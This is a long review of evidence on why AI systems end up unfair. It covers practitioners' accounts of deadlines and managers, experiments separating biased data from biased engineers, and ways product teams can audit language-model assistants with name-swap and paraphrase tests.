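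Lack of time remains a common complaint and was among the difficulties practitioners reported to de Souza Santos and colleagues in 2024. Newer evidence also suggests that engineers go along with work that troubles them. According to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), researchers at the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo published a survey of 421 developers in January 2026. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, and most said they would turn a blind eye if their work put them in a compromising position. The survey took place in 2024 and covered ethical problems in general. Developers may also act differently in a real dilemma than they say they would in an imagined one.

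None of these studies counted how many people companies employ to work on fairness, so they can't show whether fairness teams have grown or shrunk overall. Widder's 2024 paper describes one prominent cut, in which Microsoft laid off an AI ethics team and defended the decision. That layoff reveals little about the rest of the industry, or even about how much fairness work Microsoft's other teams do.

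All of this evidence also dates from before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, so it can't show how US politics has since affected work that companies describe as fairness. Even before then, one of Ali's interviewees avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" with product teams because she thought they were loaded, and offered to help make a better product instead. If other practitioners do the same, counting job titles or projects that mention fairness will underestimate how much of the work continues, and the count could fall simply because people have changed the label.

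### Do individuals have more power than they admit?

Almost all of this evidence comes from people explaining why they couldn't do more, and they may overstate their employers' role because blaming an employer is more comfortable than blaming oneself. *The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023), based on interviews with 40 developers, gives some support to this suspicion. The developers had some authority to intervene in the systems they worked on, but often did not realise how many ethical decisions they were already making. For instance, an engineer who chooses which records to drop as outliers may be deciding how well the model will serve a small group, and usually doesn't need permission to choose differently.

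Some of the engineers in Widder's study did change the outcome. One researcher, worried that a facial-identification project would lead to bias and surveillance, persuaded his managers to work instead on verification, which checks whether two pictures show the same person. He argued that they didn't have enough staff for the harder task. A developer of hospital software refused to carry out a rushed update that he thought would endanger patients, and told his manager to discipline or fire him. The managers reconsidered whether they needed the update.

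Colleagues can also use an ethics team as an excuse not to work on fairness themselves. Some product staff told Ali's interviewees that fairness was somebody else's problem and tried to hand them all the work, even though only the product staff understood the model. People have a reason to put off this work if they all think the organisation is responsible for it.

Individual objections are an unreliable safeguard. Widder and colleagues heard from people whose employers replaced them. One, who had turned down a contract, later thought it might have been better to accept it and do the work badly. The engineers whose objections succeeded often had some advantage, such as seniority, scarce skills or an argument that suited the company. The study included only people with ethical concerns who chose to respond, so it is not a basis for estimating how often objections work.

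Whether anyone notices a fairness problem depends largely on individuals, because many problems are visible only to people close to the model and its data. Once someone has reported a problem, managers decide whether the team gets time to fix it. Training engineers to recognise unfairness would help them notice more problems, but in the cases above, engineers had recognised the problem and even designed a solution before a manager or client turned it down.

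### Does fairness work pay for itself?

Many practitioners argue that fairness is profitable, which would make companies easier to persuade. Half of Pant's interviewees expected an unfair system to lose its owner money, though only three mentioned damage to reputation. Some of Rakova's interviewees told their employers that fixing a problem before launch costs much less than fixing it afterwards. One of Hopkins and Booth's interviewees, who ran a consulting and tools company, called bias the "biggest business concern" for firms adopting machine learning.

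These are opinions, and people who want a budget have a reason to hold them. Parts of the argument have better evidence. Earnest's $2.5 million settlement shows that an unfair model can be expensive. One of Ali's interviewees often met product teams who feared that fairness changes would make their models less accurate, but said that in practice the changes hadn't. This is one person's experience, but it is plausible, because a team can sometimes choose a fairer model of almost the same quality.

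The business case is weak because it depends on someone noticing the harm and making the company pay. In the invented example, even an early test costing $60,000 is a bad investment if the company expects to lose only $50,000 without it. If the company also had to pay a penalty equal to the compensation, its expected loss would double to $100,000 and the early test would be worth running. A late test costing $260,000 still would not be. Ali's interviewees agreed that regulation would make senior leaders take fairness seriously, especially if it carried fines, although some feared that uniform rules would suit some products poorly.

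A company could measure the benefit of early fairness reviews more directly by giving them to a randomly chosen half of its new products, then comparing delays, complaints and repair costs over the next two years. The comparison would probably need many products, because expensive scandals are rare and a few dozen launches might include none.

Such a trial could show that reviews save money when unfairness is a defect, but it wouldn't help when the client is paying for the unfairness. A marketing consultancy assigned one of Widder's interviewees to build a model that would find people likely to take on more debt than they could afford, so that a lender could sell them high-interest loans. A more accurate model would have earned the client more and done more harm. The interviewee objected without success and left. He doubted that the firm ever used the model, because he had been the only person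 on the project with much software development skill.

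## Do practitioners' own biases make systems unfair?

Many practitioners blame human bias for unfair systems, as well as data, deadlines and managers. In *Ethics in the Age of AI*, Pant, Hoda and colleagues (2023) surveyed 100 people who build AI systems about what made it hard to build them ethically. More respondents named human bias than any other human-related challenge. One wrote that people's bias "tends to seep into the logic used to build the AI".

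Pant and colleagues write that "the majority" gave this answer, but their table of findings puts the share at 41%, and they list 42 people who gave it. The share is still large, as they list only 18 people for the next most common human-related challenge, the difficulty of foreseeing a system's consequences.

The survey covered ethics in general, and 71 respondents had worked on AI for two years or less. Several published answers mention "limits" or "human limitations", so a question may have prompted people to write about human failings. Only eight respondents mentioned poor or insufficient data, but data came up far more often in Pant's interviews about fairness.

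Most of the answers were also general statements about people rather than reports of something that had gone wrong. Seven respondents said that developers' biases pass into their systems, but one called the process unconscious, and people can't easily observe a bias they aren't aware of. The survey shows that many practitioners believe their biases affect their products, but it can't show whether they are right.

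### Prejudice, lack of knowledge and assumptions

People use the word "bias" for at least three problems, which need different remedies. Some developers are prejudiced, meaning they expect less of a group or care less about it. Others know too little about a group to notice that a product fails it. Developers also build in assumptions without realising they had a choice.

Prejudice can affect a system even if nobody writes a discriminatory rule, because it can influence which results people check. Mothilal, Lalani and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 practitioners for *Talking About the Assumption in the Room* and found that most handled assumptions only after something unexpected happened. One technical lead said the team took some things for granted until a model performed surprisingly well, and only then looked for mistakes in the data.

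Suppose a dataset for predicting maths scores contains ten faults. Five each lower women's predicted scores by 4 points, and the other five do the same to men's, so together the faults favour neither group. An engineer who expects men to be better at maths will be more suspicious of results that favour women. If he corrects four faults that hurt men but only one that hurts women, the remaining faults will lower women's scores by 16 points and men's by 4. The model will then underrate women by 12 points relative to men, even though every correction was right.

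Some practitioners openly defend unequal treatment. One respondent to the survey wrote that if statistics link an ethnic group to an outcome that is bad for business, it is "counter-intuitive for us programmers" to ignore the link. A person can hold this view without disliking any group, but a US lender that acted on it would be guilty of disparate treatment.

Lack of knowledge is the problem practitioners describe most concretely. The image-captioning team that replaced "doctor" and "nurse" with "healthcare professional" also received complaints from many customers that its product recognised celebrities from some countries but routinely misidentified major celebrities from others. A developer told Holstein and colleagues that adding more photos sounded easy, but nobody on the team knew all the faces. The developer said of a Taiwanese celebrity with too few photos, "I actually don't know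 what they look like", but said Beyoncé would have been no problem.

The team therefore couldn't check its fix. Suppose a search for the celebrity's name returns 100 photos, and 30 of them show somebody else. A person who recognizes the celebrity can delete those 30 in a few minutes, but a team that doesn't may train the model on photos of which 30% are mislabeled and think the problem is solved.

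A team's knowledge also affects which groups it thinks to test. A technical director told Holstein and colleagues that people usually start with attributes such as ethnicity and gender, but that the groups should depend on the product. For software that grades writing, the important difference may be whether the writer is a native speaker. Of the survey respondents who saw the question, 62% said help identifying the relevant groups would be very or extremely useful.

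Several teams met to brainstorm what could go wrong with their products so that they could watch for it. In such meetings, teams can list only the problems that someone present can imagine. The captioning developer pointed out that no one on the team was an expert in all types of bias, especially across cultures.

Assumptions are harder to notice than gaps in knowledge because they feel like facts. Mothilal and colleagues illustrate this with an invented manager whose software predicts how well a tuberculosis drug will work. She uses only one federal agency's data because her team is familiar with it, and her young colleagues group patients by age in a way that reflects their own youth. Nobody in the story is prejudiced against older rural patients, but the software favours young adults in the suburbs. With other choices, the team might have found serious side effects in the older rural patients.

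The real interviewees described similar choices. A machine-learning scientist said the team lacked the time to check everything and assumed that empty fields in the data had no meaning. But a blank can mean something. Suppose a company has 900 records from a majority group and 100 from a minority, and its form asks for the name of a previous employer. If 5% of the majority and 40% of the minority leave this blank, and the team deletes incomplete records, 855 majority records and 60 minority records will remain. The minority's share falls from 10% to 6.6%, and the people removed are those with the least work history.

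Assumptions can also enter through the categories a team chooses. Suppose a team in London includes "suit", "wedding dress" and "costume" in its labels for photos of clothing. Somebody labelling a photo of a bride in a red sari may well choose "costume", because the people who wrote the list think of a wedding dress as a white gown.

In *Products of Positionality*, Scheuerman and Brubaker (2024) trace how technology workers shape concepts of identity in computer vision, the field that teaches software to interpret images. "Positionality" means the standpoint a person's background gives them. *How Data Workers Shape Datasets* makes a similar point about the people companies hire to collect and label images, although clients often expect these workers to be as objective as machines.

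People who later use a dataset may never learn about these choices. *Do Datasets Have Politics?* (2021) examined 114 publications that introduced computer-vision datasets, from a collection of about 500. Their authors tended to value impartiality over stating their own standpoint, and universal categories over ones that suit a particular place. When a list of clothing looks universal, people have no reason to ask who wrote it.

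Some companies keep "assumption trackers", where staff record their assumptions and who should deal with them. One practitioner interviewed by Mothilal and colleagues said that the entries are mostly simple descriptions, which rarely explain why the team made an assumption or what would follow if it were false. Staff also can't record assumptions that nobody has noticed.

Practitioners still described these problems in *Beyond the Algorithm*, a dissertation for which Malone-Gawu (2025) interviewed nine people. Malone-Gawu listed "exclusionary design assumptions" among the sources of bias, along with historical inequality and pressure to work fast. Nine interviews are too few to show how common such assumptions are, and the dissertation began from the theory that overlapping forms of disadvantage shape technology, so it was likely to find them.

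### An experiment with about 400 engineers

*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) used a randomised experiment to separate the effect of developers' biases from the effect of the data they work with, which interviews can't do. About 400 engineers all built algorithms to predict people's maths test scores from the sort of facts that appear on a job application. Each engineer then applied their algorithm to 20,000 people who were not in the training data.

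The scores came from an OECD survey of adult skills, in which a carefully chosen sample of the population takes a standardised test. The researchers therefore knew the right answer for everyone without relying on the opinion of an employer or a teacher.

About four-fifths of the engineers were students who did the task as graded homework for an intensive machine-learning course at a large university. They had 1.2 years of work experience on average, and 31% had worked as software engineers at a household-name company. The others were 60 freelancers with an average of 3.9 years' experience. According to the published summary, the freelancers made up 20% of the engineers, which would mean 300 engineers in total. But the summary also reports 8.2 million predictions, which implies about 410 engineers if each made one prediction for each of the 20,000 people. In that case, the freelancers made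 up about 15%.

Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) had described the design in a public registry, also under the title *Biased Programmers?*. They planned to recruit 200 freelancers, so experienced engineers made up a smaller part of the experiment than intended. They randomly assigned the engineers to four groups.

| Training data | Extra help | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative | None | The most direct picture of what skewed data do; the comparison group |
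| Representative | None | Less biased predictions, and engineers worked longer |
| Unrepresentative | A non-technical reminder that algorithms can be biased | More accurate predictions, mainly because they varied less |
| Unrepresentative | The reminder and a jargon-free paper on correcting unrepresentative data | Less bias among engineers who understood the paper, but most didn't follow it |

The unrepresentative data had realistic gaps. According to the registered plan, it over-represented people who fit the stereotype of who is good at maths. To see the effect, suppose half of women and half of men score 300 and the rest score 240, so both groups average 270. If the data includes every man but leaves out 40 of the 50 high scorers among 100 women, the remaining women average 250. An algorithm that learns from this data will rate women 20 points below equally able men, even if its engineer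 has no prejudice.

The researchers measured bias by comparing each prediction with the person's real score and by giving the algorithms pairs of candidates who were identical except for gender. Any difference between predictions within a pair must come from the gender field. The second test can miss indirect discrimination, such as a penalty for career breaks, which the comparison with real scores can reveal.

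Biased data caused most of the bias in the predictions. About a third of the benefit of representative data came from the engineers' effort. Engineers with better data spent more hours on the task and responded more strongly to higher rewards. This makes sense because an extra hour of work improves an algorithm more when the data are good. Bad data therefore do more damage than their errors alone, since they also discourage the engineers who might have corrected them.

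The engineers also took a test of implicit bias, which infers associations that people may not admit to, in this case between gender and careers. Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that engineers who were female, from minorities or low in implicit bias wrote less biased code. The news site VentureBeat initially reported the study as showing that white men were the worst at reducing AI bias, then corrected its article.

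This evidence is stronger for women than for Black or Latino engineers. About 120 of the engineers (29%) were women, but only about 20 (5%) were Black or Latino. With about five Black or Latino engineers in each of the four experimental groups, the study could have detected only a very large difference for them. The psychological test also measured associations between men and careers, which may not match beliefs about who is good at maths.

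An algorithm can become more accurate without becoming less biased. Suppose a woman's real score is 270 and three engineers' algorithms predict 240, 250 and 260. After a reminder, the engineers take more care and their algorithms predict 248, 250 and 252. The average squared error falls from 467 to 403, but the predictions are still 20 points too low on average. Cowgill and colleagues found that the reminder improved accuracy mainly in this way.

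The technical paper's advice could reduce the bias. In the invented sample, an engineer who knew that four-fifths of the high-scoring women were missing could count each remaining one five times, which would bring women's average back to 270. Engineers who understood the advice did reduce bias, but most didn't follow it, and their algorithms were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder. A company that sends its staff a guide to fairness methods should therefore check whether anyone has applied it.

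### Do other studies agree?

In *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?*, Das, Guha and Semaan (2025) studied the same question with 19 real Bengali datasets for sentiment analysis, the task of judging whether a text is positive or negative. They trained two existing language models on each dataset, making 38 models, and tested them on sentences that differed in the gender, religion or nationality they suggested.

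Two sentences said that water is an important element of the environment, one using the word for water common in Bangladesh and the other the word common in India. One model scored the Bangladeshi version 0.98, close to the most positive score possible, and the Indian version 0.11.

Overall, 61% of the models gave higher scores to sentences suggesting men and 24% to sentences suggesting women. The split was the same for Muslims and Hindus, and was 50% to 26% for Bangladeshis and Indians. Das and colleagues also surveyed the developers of 12 of the datasets, most of whom were Muslim men from Bangladesh. The models leaned towards people like their developers, as we would expect if the developers' biases were the cause.

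Comparing datasets gives less support to that explanation. Das and colleagues found no significant link between the identity of a dataset's developers and the direction of its models' bias. The link was closest to significant for religion, but chance alone would produce one at least as strong about 27% of the time. Two datasets also each made one language model favour women and the other favour men. The developers' identity can't explain that difference, because each dataset's developers were the same for both models.

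With so few datasets, the study could easily have missed a real link. For example, if women had made two of the 12 datasets and both produced models that favoured women, compared with three of the ten that men had made, a difference that large would still arise by chance about 15% of the time. Das and colleagues trained two models on each dataset, which gave them more models to compare but no more developers. Their result fits the experiment with engineers but is much weaker evidence.

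*Studying the Transfer of Biases from Programmers to Programs* (Johansen, Pedersen and Johansen, 2020) reports an experiment in which ways of thinking that programmers had picked up from their education, line of work or other parts of their culture influenced the choices they made in a program. Cues in the working environment, such as the wording of the software's requirements, could strengthen or weaken this influence.

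Johansen and colleagues' experiment showed that people with different backgrounds write different programs, but that doesn't mean any of the programs treats a group unfairly. In their experiment, Cowgill and colleagues found no difference in unfairness between the engineers they compared, but did find that an algorithm's errors depended on who had written it. If a requirement can offset a programmer's habits, a company may be able to change the result by rewriting the requirement, which is easier than replacing its staff or changing their beliefs.

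Some biased code now comes from language models rather than people. *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?* (2026) examined programs by nine language models and the reasoning each model produced before the code. Another model judged whether the reasoning was biased. To check these judgements by hand, the researchers took 54 examples of each combination of biased or unbiased reasoning and biased or unbiased code, so the models must have written at least 54 biased programs after reasoning that looked unbiased. A developer who reads only the reasoning before accepting the code would miss the bias in these programs.

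### Why the interviews and the experiment can both be right

The engineers in the experiment had far fewer decisions to make than a product team does.

| Decision | In the experiment | In a company |
|---|---|---|
| What to predict | The researchers chose maths scores | Managers and the team choose |
| What counts as the right answer | A standardised test | Often somebody's earlier decision or opinion |
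| Which people the training data include | The researchers chose | Whoever gathers or buys the data |
| Which groups to compare | The researchers chose | The team, if it thinks of comparing any |
| How to build the algorithm | The engineer | The engineer |

Lack of knowledge and unexamined assumptions mostly affect the first four decisions. In the experiment, an engineer who would never have thought to compare men and women couldn't leave out that comparison, because the researchers made it. Engineers also couldn't choose a prejudiced label, such as managers' ratings.

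The rewards were different too. The engineers earned marks or prizes for accurate predictions about a representative group of people, so an algorithm that underrated women would earn them less. A company removes that penalty if it tests its model on data as skewed as the training data.

Biased programmers and biased data are also harder to separate in a company. In the experiment, the researchers deliberately removed people from the data, so any resulting bias was attributed to the data. In a company, the same people may be missing because a team used a familiar source or deleted incomplete records. The model would be equally biased, but a person's assumption would have caused it. The finding that data cause most of the bias is therefore compatible with the view that people cause most of it earlier in the project.

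This does not support everything practitioners say. Some survey respondents thought that bias passes from a developer's mind into the code, which is the last row of the table. The experiment tested that row and found no difference between more and less biased engineers. The accounts of blind spots are more convincing because they involve particular failures that customers noticed. The captioning developer knew that the team had failed to recognise certain celebrities, and why it would struggle to fix the problem.

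It is unclear from the interviews how much unfairness comes from blind spots and how much from shortages of data, time or authority. An experiment could estimate this better by giving teams an open-ended task, such as building a tool to shortlist job applicants, and letting them choose the label, the data and the groups to test. Researchers could then count the harmed groups each team overlooked. The study would be expensive because it would need days of work from whole teams, rather than one person doing a homework assignment.

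### Would more diverse teams build fairer systems?

The experiment supports one argument for mixed teams, though a narrower one than usual. Cowgill and colleagues found that engineers from the same demographic group tended to make the same errors, especially engineers of the same gender. Two men's algorithms were more likely to be wrong about the same people than a man's and a woman's, so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's cancelled out more errors than averaging two men's.

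The gain depends on the correlation between the two sets of errors, written *r*, which is 1 if they always match and 0 if they are unrelated. If each algorithm has a typical error of 20 points, the average of the two has a typical error of

20 × √((1 + *r*) / 2)

If the two algorithms' errors have a hypothetical correlation of 0.8, the average of their predictions is wrong by about 19 points, which is hardly an improvement. With a correlation of 0.2, it is wrong by 15.5 points. The calculation assumes that neither algorithm is wrong in a consistent direction. If both underrate women by 20 points because they learned from the same skewed sample, so will their average. A mixed team that works with bad data will therefore make more accurate predictions without removing the bias that the data cause.

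The researchers also did the averaging themselves, using algorithms that people had written separately, and did not observe mixed teams working together. Most product teams build one model together, and their members may talk each other into the same mistakes. To get the benefit, a company would need to have two people build models independently and then combine the results. Gender is only a rough guide to whose errors will differ, so the company could also pair people with different training or methods.

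Diversity probably helps more with gaps in knowledge, because a colleague from Taiwan might have recognised the celebrities. But Holstein and colleagues concluded that more diverse hiring "may be helpful yet insufficient" for products with users all over the world. A team of ten can't include somebody from every country. Belonging to a group also doesn't mean knowing every way a system can fail its members.

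Recruiters should also not expect a woman to write an algorithm that is fairer to women merely because she is a woman, since Cowgill's results give no reason to think she will. A few of the teams in Holstein's study tested for the skill directly by giving job candidates quizzes on spotting bias and unfairness. Employees who spot a problem still need the authority to get it fixed.

In the experiment, replacing the data improved fairness far more than any characteristic of the engineers did. This weakens the idea that a company can overcome biased data through hiring. People from excluded groups still deserve fair hiring, whether or not they improve the product.

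Teams can also get knowledge they lack from others. In Holstein's survey, 67% of those asked said that tools for pooling knowledge of fairness problems between teams would be very or extremely useful. One version is a shared set of test examples, to which teams in Taipei and Nairobi could each add faces they know. Holstein and colleagues also suggest recruiting outsiders for particular tasks. If the captioning team had known about its problem with Taiwanese celebrities, paying someone from Taiwan to check photos for an afternoon would have solved it.

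## What changes when a team builds on a language model it did not train?

The engineers in the experiment on maths scores wrote their own algorithms and could inspect the data behind them. Many teams now do neither, and instead pay for access to a large language model and build a product around it. Such a model is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) uses the term "downstream developer" for anyone who modifies another organisation's model. The companies that train these models are unlikely to have the capacity or specialist knowledge to adapt them to every use, so downstream developers do much of that work.

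A team usually begins with the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. Suppose a housing association wants an assistant that replies to tenants' messages about repairs. Its developers write standing instructions, such as "Send an engineer the same day if somebody is at risk." For each message, software adds passages that seem relevant from the association's repair manual, and the model writes a reply. The team can change its instructions in minutes, without gathering or labelling any data.

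If an assistant built on a supplier's model treats some tenants worse than others, the team can't add or reweight training examples of a neglected group, because the supplier holds the training data and rarely discloses what it contains. The team also has no ready-made error rate to compare across groups, because the assistant replies in paragraphs of text and many different replies would be good.

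Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Bias to Positionality*, argue that the word "bias" fits language models badly because no standard exists for judging it in a story a model writes, whereas the law provides one for loan decisions. They prefer to ask what position the text takes and who gave the model that position. This is convincing for fiction and opinion, but less so for a repairs assistant, whose replies contain decisions that a team can compare, such as whether to send an engineer today.

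### How teams judge the answers

van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 people between February and May 2025, most of whom built products on models that other companies had trained. Their employers ranged from startups to very large firms. Twelve described starting with "vibe checks", in which somebody tries the product and judges the answers by feel. A team that trains its own model can set aside some of its labelled data for testing, but these teams had to create test questions from nothing.

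The result of a vibe check depends on who does it. One team gave its chatbot to a young Black woman, who said it seemed "really patronizing", which the developers hadn't noticed. They accepted her judgement but couldn't tell from it whether to change the instructions on tone, the character the chatbot played or the length of its answers.

Seventeen of the 19 people interviewed had similar trouble turning test results into improvements. A bad answer can come from the prompt, the document search, the model or its settings, and these affect one another. A product with five such parts and three options for each has 243 possible versions. Van der Maden and colleagues recommend changing one part at a time, which leaves ten alternatives to try, but the team could miss a fix that requires several changes together. The interviews covered testing in general, so it is unclear how many of these teams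 looked for unfairness.

### Why published measures go unused

Researchers have published many ways to measure representational harm in generated text. Some are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. StereoSet, for example, has prompts that could elicit stereotypes and a score for how often a model produces them. Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, asked 12 people who measured such harm as part of their job whether these tools helped. They interviewed each person for an hour between June and August 2024 and asked for a start-to-finish account of how that person had measured a representational harm.

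All 12 participants had run into obstacles that kept them from using published tools, and no more than two of them used any one tool. Five said they couldn't use any. The most common complaints were that a tool didn't measure what it was supposed to, or didn't fit the product. One researcher examined a dataset meant to reveal gender bias in software that detects hate speech, and found that many of its examples merely contained words about gender. Another participant needed tests for workplace situations, but the available ones resembled casual chat.

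Half the participants also distrusted any public benchmark because the supplier might have trained the model on it. Suppose a model produces a stereotype for 20% of prompts it has never seen, but it was trained on 700 of a benchmark's 1,000 prompts, along with acceptable answers. If it has memorised those answers, it will produce a stereotype for only 60 of the 1,000 prompts, or 6%. The team can't correct the figure without knowing what was in the training data. Some participants therefore used public benchmarks only as inspiration for private ones.

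Even a trustworthy score can be hard to use. One participant said that "you end up with a number" and must decide when that number becomes a problem. Others had no time to search for existing tools, or couldn't send customers' data to an outside service. One company wanted a short list of cases that must never fail, but its researcher didn't know how to choose 30 from a large benchmark. Some participants put off measuring harms they didn't know how to fix.

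The researchers prompted people with a list of seven qualities that a good measure should have, including validity and fit, which probably made those complaints more common. *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024), the first report on the interviews, reports concerns about validity and about fit from 11 of 12 interviewees each, whereas the later paper attributes both concerns to everyone. Harvey and colleagues got one interview from 73 cold emails, so people frustrated with the tools may be over-represented.

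### Changing only the name

A team can run one useful test itself by sending the model the same request several times, changing only a detail that suggests the user's group, and comparing the answers. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) traces this method to a 2004 experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers invented résumés with racially suggestive names and found substantial differences in callback rates.

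The housing association could send the model a message about a broken boiler, signed in turn with two names common in group X and two common in group Y. It should also reword the message without changing its meaning and send that version with the group X names, to see how much the answers vary for reasons unrelated to the tenant. Suppose it collects 400 answers for each version and gets these results.

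| What the team compares | Names from group X | Names from group Y | Names from group X, message reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length | 142 words | 139 words | 131 words |
| Tone: answers that apologise | 61% | 58% | 66% |
| Refusals to help | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Recommendation: an engineer the same day | 70% | 58% | 69% |

The differences in length and apologies are smaller than those from rewording, so they aren't evidence of unequal treatment. The gap in recommendations is 12 points between groups but only one point between wordings. Chance would produce a gap that large less than one time in a thousand. The team should still look at each name separately. If the two names from group Y got 57% and 59%, the group is a plausible explanation. If they got 46% and 70%, something about the first name may be responsible, such as the age or social class it suggests.

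The team needs many answers because a model usually chooses its words partly at random and can answer the same message differently each time. If it recommends a same-day visit for a message half the time, two copies of that message will get different recommendations half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 50% and 40%, the team needs about 390 answers for each group. For a gap between 50% and 45% it needs about 1,560, and to detect refusals rising from 1% to 2% it needs about 2,300. Testing many messages with fewer repeats of each is better than collecting 400 answers to one message, which would reveal little about the others.

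Many studies skip these precautions. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers have paid little attention to whether models answer consistently when given the same input again. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, show how this can mislead. When they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, the model changed its answer to 14.9% of them, but it also changed 14.1% when they only paraphrased a sentence. Without the second figure, a reader might conclude that gender had altered the diagnosis for one patient in seven. Still, with the same method, they found clear gender bias when a model guessed people's occupations from short biographies.

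The direction of the changes also matters. Suppose changing the tenant's name changes the recommendation for 150 of 1,000 messages. If 75 tenants lose a same-day visit and 75 gain one, neither group is worse off overall, although the service is arbitrary for both. If losses and gains were equally likely, a split more uneven than 87 to 63 would occur less than one time in twenty.

Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, applied most of these precautions to medical advice. They gave 17 models descriptions of patients in pain that differed only in race and sex. Some descriptions stated the patient's race and sex, and others suggested them with a name. The cases the researchers wrote themselves used two names per group. Each comparison used the same seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices. None of the 1,386 comparisons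 in their larger study remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

This is good evidence that these models rated pain similarly for everyone on this task. The evidence about opioids is weaker because the smaller study couldn't rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points in who would get them. The commercial models named date from 2025, so the result may not hold for those on sale in late 2026.

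### What the test misses

A name is only one clue to a person's group. Young and Matthews cite research in which models made racist decisions based on dialect alone, and a study of 14.8 million prompts in which different clues to the same group had only partly overlapping effects on the answers. A product could therefore pass a fairness test based on names and still treat speakers of a dialect worse.

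The housing association could test this by rewriting its message in Scots. The Scots version would change many words at once, and a model may react to any of them, so the paraphrase used for comparison should change about as many. Yang and colleagues matched their paraphrases this way.

If tenants' names caused the 12-point gap, deleting them before the messages reach the model would close it. But other clues to identity would remain, as they do when a team drops a sex column from its data. Young and Matthews mention a study in which nine models could pick up clues to applicants' identity from the wording of résumés stripped of personal details.

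Another experiment covered hiring, lending and medical triage. Asking models to rank people instead of rating them changed the results about as much as changing the names did.

Other failures affect everyone who sends a given message, so comparing replies to different names would not reveal them. The chatbot that seemed patronising may have written the same thing to every user. People from different groups also ask about different things. If the assistant answers questions about boilers well but questions about prayer rooms badly, changing the name on a boiler question will not reveal the problem.

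### Users the supplier did not have in mind

Varuvel Dennison, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe many failures of this kind in *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts*. In June and July 2025 they interviewed ten developers and seven specialists in fields such as farming and medicine, who had worked on eight non-profit services in seven countries. Two of the researchers had helped build three of the services, but neither was interviewed.

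An Indian service that writes lesson plans used Caesar salad, which many rural pupils would never have seen, to teach children about nutrients. Its developers fixed this by changing the prompt to ask for Indian examples. Food also varies within India, so for one state they had the model produce examples for three regions and let teachers choose.

Prompts worked less well for dialects. Farmers in Tamil Nadu used local words for "fever" that a veterinary chatbot didn't recognise. The developers added these words to the prompt until there were too many to maintain, then asked farmers to use standard Tamil. This kept the service running, but farmers who don't speak standard Tamil comfortably had to adapt. A better-funded farming service in Bihar built a glossary that linked words in Bhojpuri, a regional language, to Hindi words the model recognised.

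Teams still had to gather data when no available model was good enough. A service that assesses children's reading collected about 2,500 hours of speech from 180,000 children, because existing speech recognisers worked poorly on children's voices.

The teams checked carefully for inaccurate or dangerous answers, but subtler harms such as bias over caste or identity "received no attention due to limited time and resources". These teams were trying to serve neglected groups, so teams with less interest in the problem are unlikely to do better.

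### Who is responsible for an unfair answer?

Several layers of decisions shape each answer, and no single organisation controls them all. The table adapts the layers that Murray-Rust and colleagues describe and adds the product's own documents as a separate layer. The examples come from the interview studies.

| Layer | Who controls it | A problem that could start there |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | Supplier | Lessons for Indian pupils mention Caesar salad |
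| Tuning, in which people rate answers and the supplier sets rules | Supplier | Safeguards work less well in some languages than in English |
| Standing instructions | Product team | A chatbot seems patronising |
| The product's own documents | Product team | A health assistant can't explain a benefit for families with a baby girl, because nobody has added the policy |
| The conversation | User, within limits the team sets | A farmer describes an illness in a local dialect |

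Most of these problems could start in more than one layer. A patronising tone might come from the team's instructions or from the supplier's tuning, and the team can change only its instructions. It can sometimes make up for a fault in another layer by changing its own, as with the request for Indian examples. But a change made for good reasons may unintentionally weaken the supplier's safeguards.

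The supplier knows how it built the model but may never see how customers use it. The product team has access to the users and perhaps their personal data, but knows little about the model's design. Deng and colleagues report that researchers call this limit on what each party can see the "accountability horizon". An audit for bias may need information from both, and each has reasons to keep its information confidential.

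The supplier and the team can also each assume that the other has dealt with the problem. Some of Harvey's participants said colleagues saw no need to measure openly demeaning text because they thought well-tuned models were so unlikely to produce it. The colleagues may be right about slurs, but a supplier can't have tested the housing association's instructions and repair manual, and the 12-point gap might appear only when the model uses them.

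A sensible division of work would have the supplier test the model in general and publish the method and results, while the product team tests the finished product. The team would still depend on the supplier to fix any problem it couldn't solve by writing instructions, supplying documents or deleting names. A large customer could press for a fix by threatening to buy another model, but a small charity has less influence.

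### When the supplier changes the model

A test result applies only to the version the team tested. Young and Matthews found that the same White male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% of answers from one model setup and 93% from another. The setups differed in the model and in other ways, such as the software that ran it, but this gap is far wider than any difference they detected between patients. They recommend testing every setup that an organisation uses.

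Suppose the housing association closes its gap by adding an instruction to judge urgency only from the fault described. After the supplier's next update, the model may give that instruction less weight, and the gap may return even though the association has changed nothing. The team will find out only if it runs the test again.

Short lists of cases that must not fail, like the 30 that one company wanted, make testing easier to repeat. Each case also needs repeated runs, because a prompt that produces an offensive answer one time in 50 will pass a single run 98% of the time but will pass 100 runs in a row only about 13% of the time.

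The farming service that built the Bhojpuri glossary has a similar arrangement for speech recognition. Its staff prepared correct transcripts of farmers' recordings, and they compare the output of every new speech recogniser with these transcripts. Mistakes in farming terms count especially heavily in the score, because confusing mushrooms with lentils can ruin the advice.

A team can avoid unexpected updates by running a model with downloadable weights on its own computers, as some hospitals do. The team then has to maintain the model and may miss improvements. One African health service trained its own model for Swahili because those on the market weren't good enough, but commercial models later outperformed it.

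### Old obstacles in new products

Buying a model removes some of the work that earlier practitioners complained about. The repairs assistant needs no labelled examples of past decisions, so it can't learn directly from a manager's prejudiced choices, although the supplier's training text may contain plenty of prejudice. A name test also doesn't require knowing real users' race or sex, which many companies could not collect.

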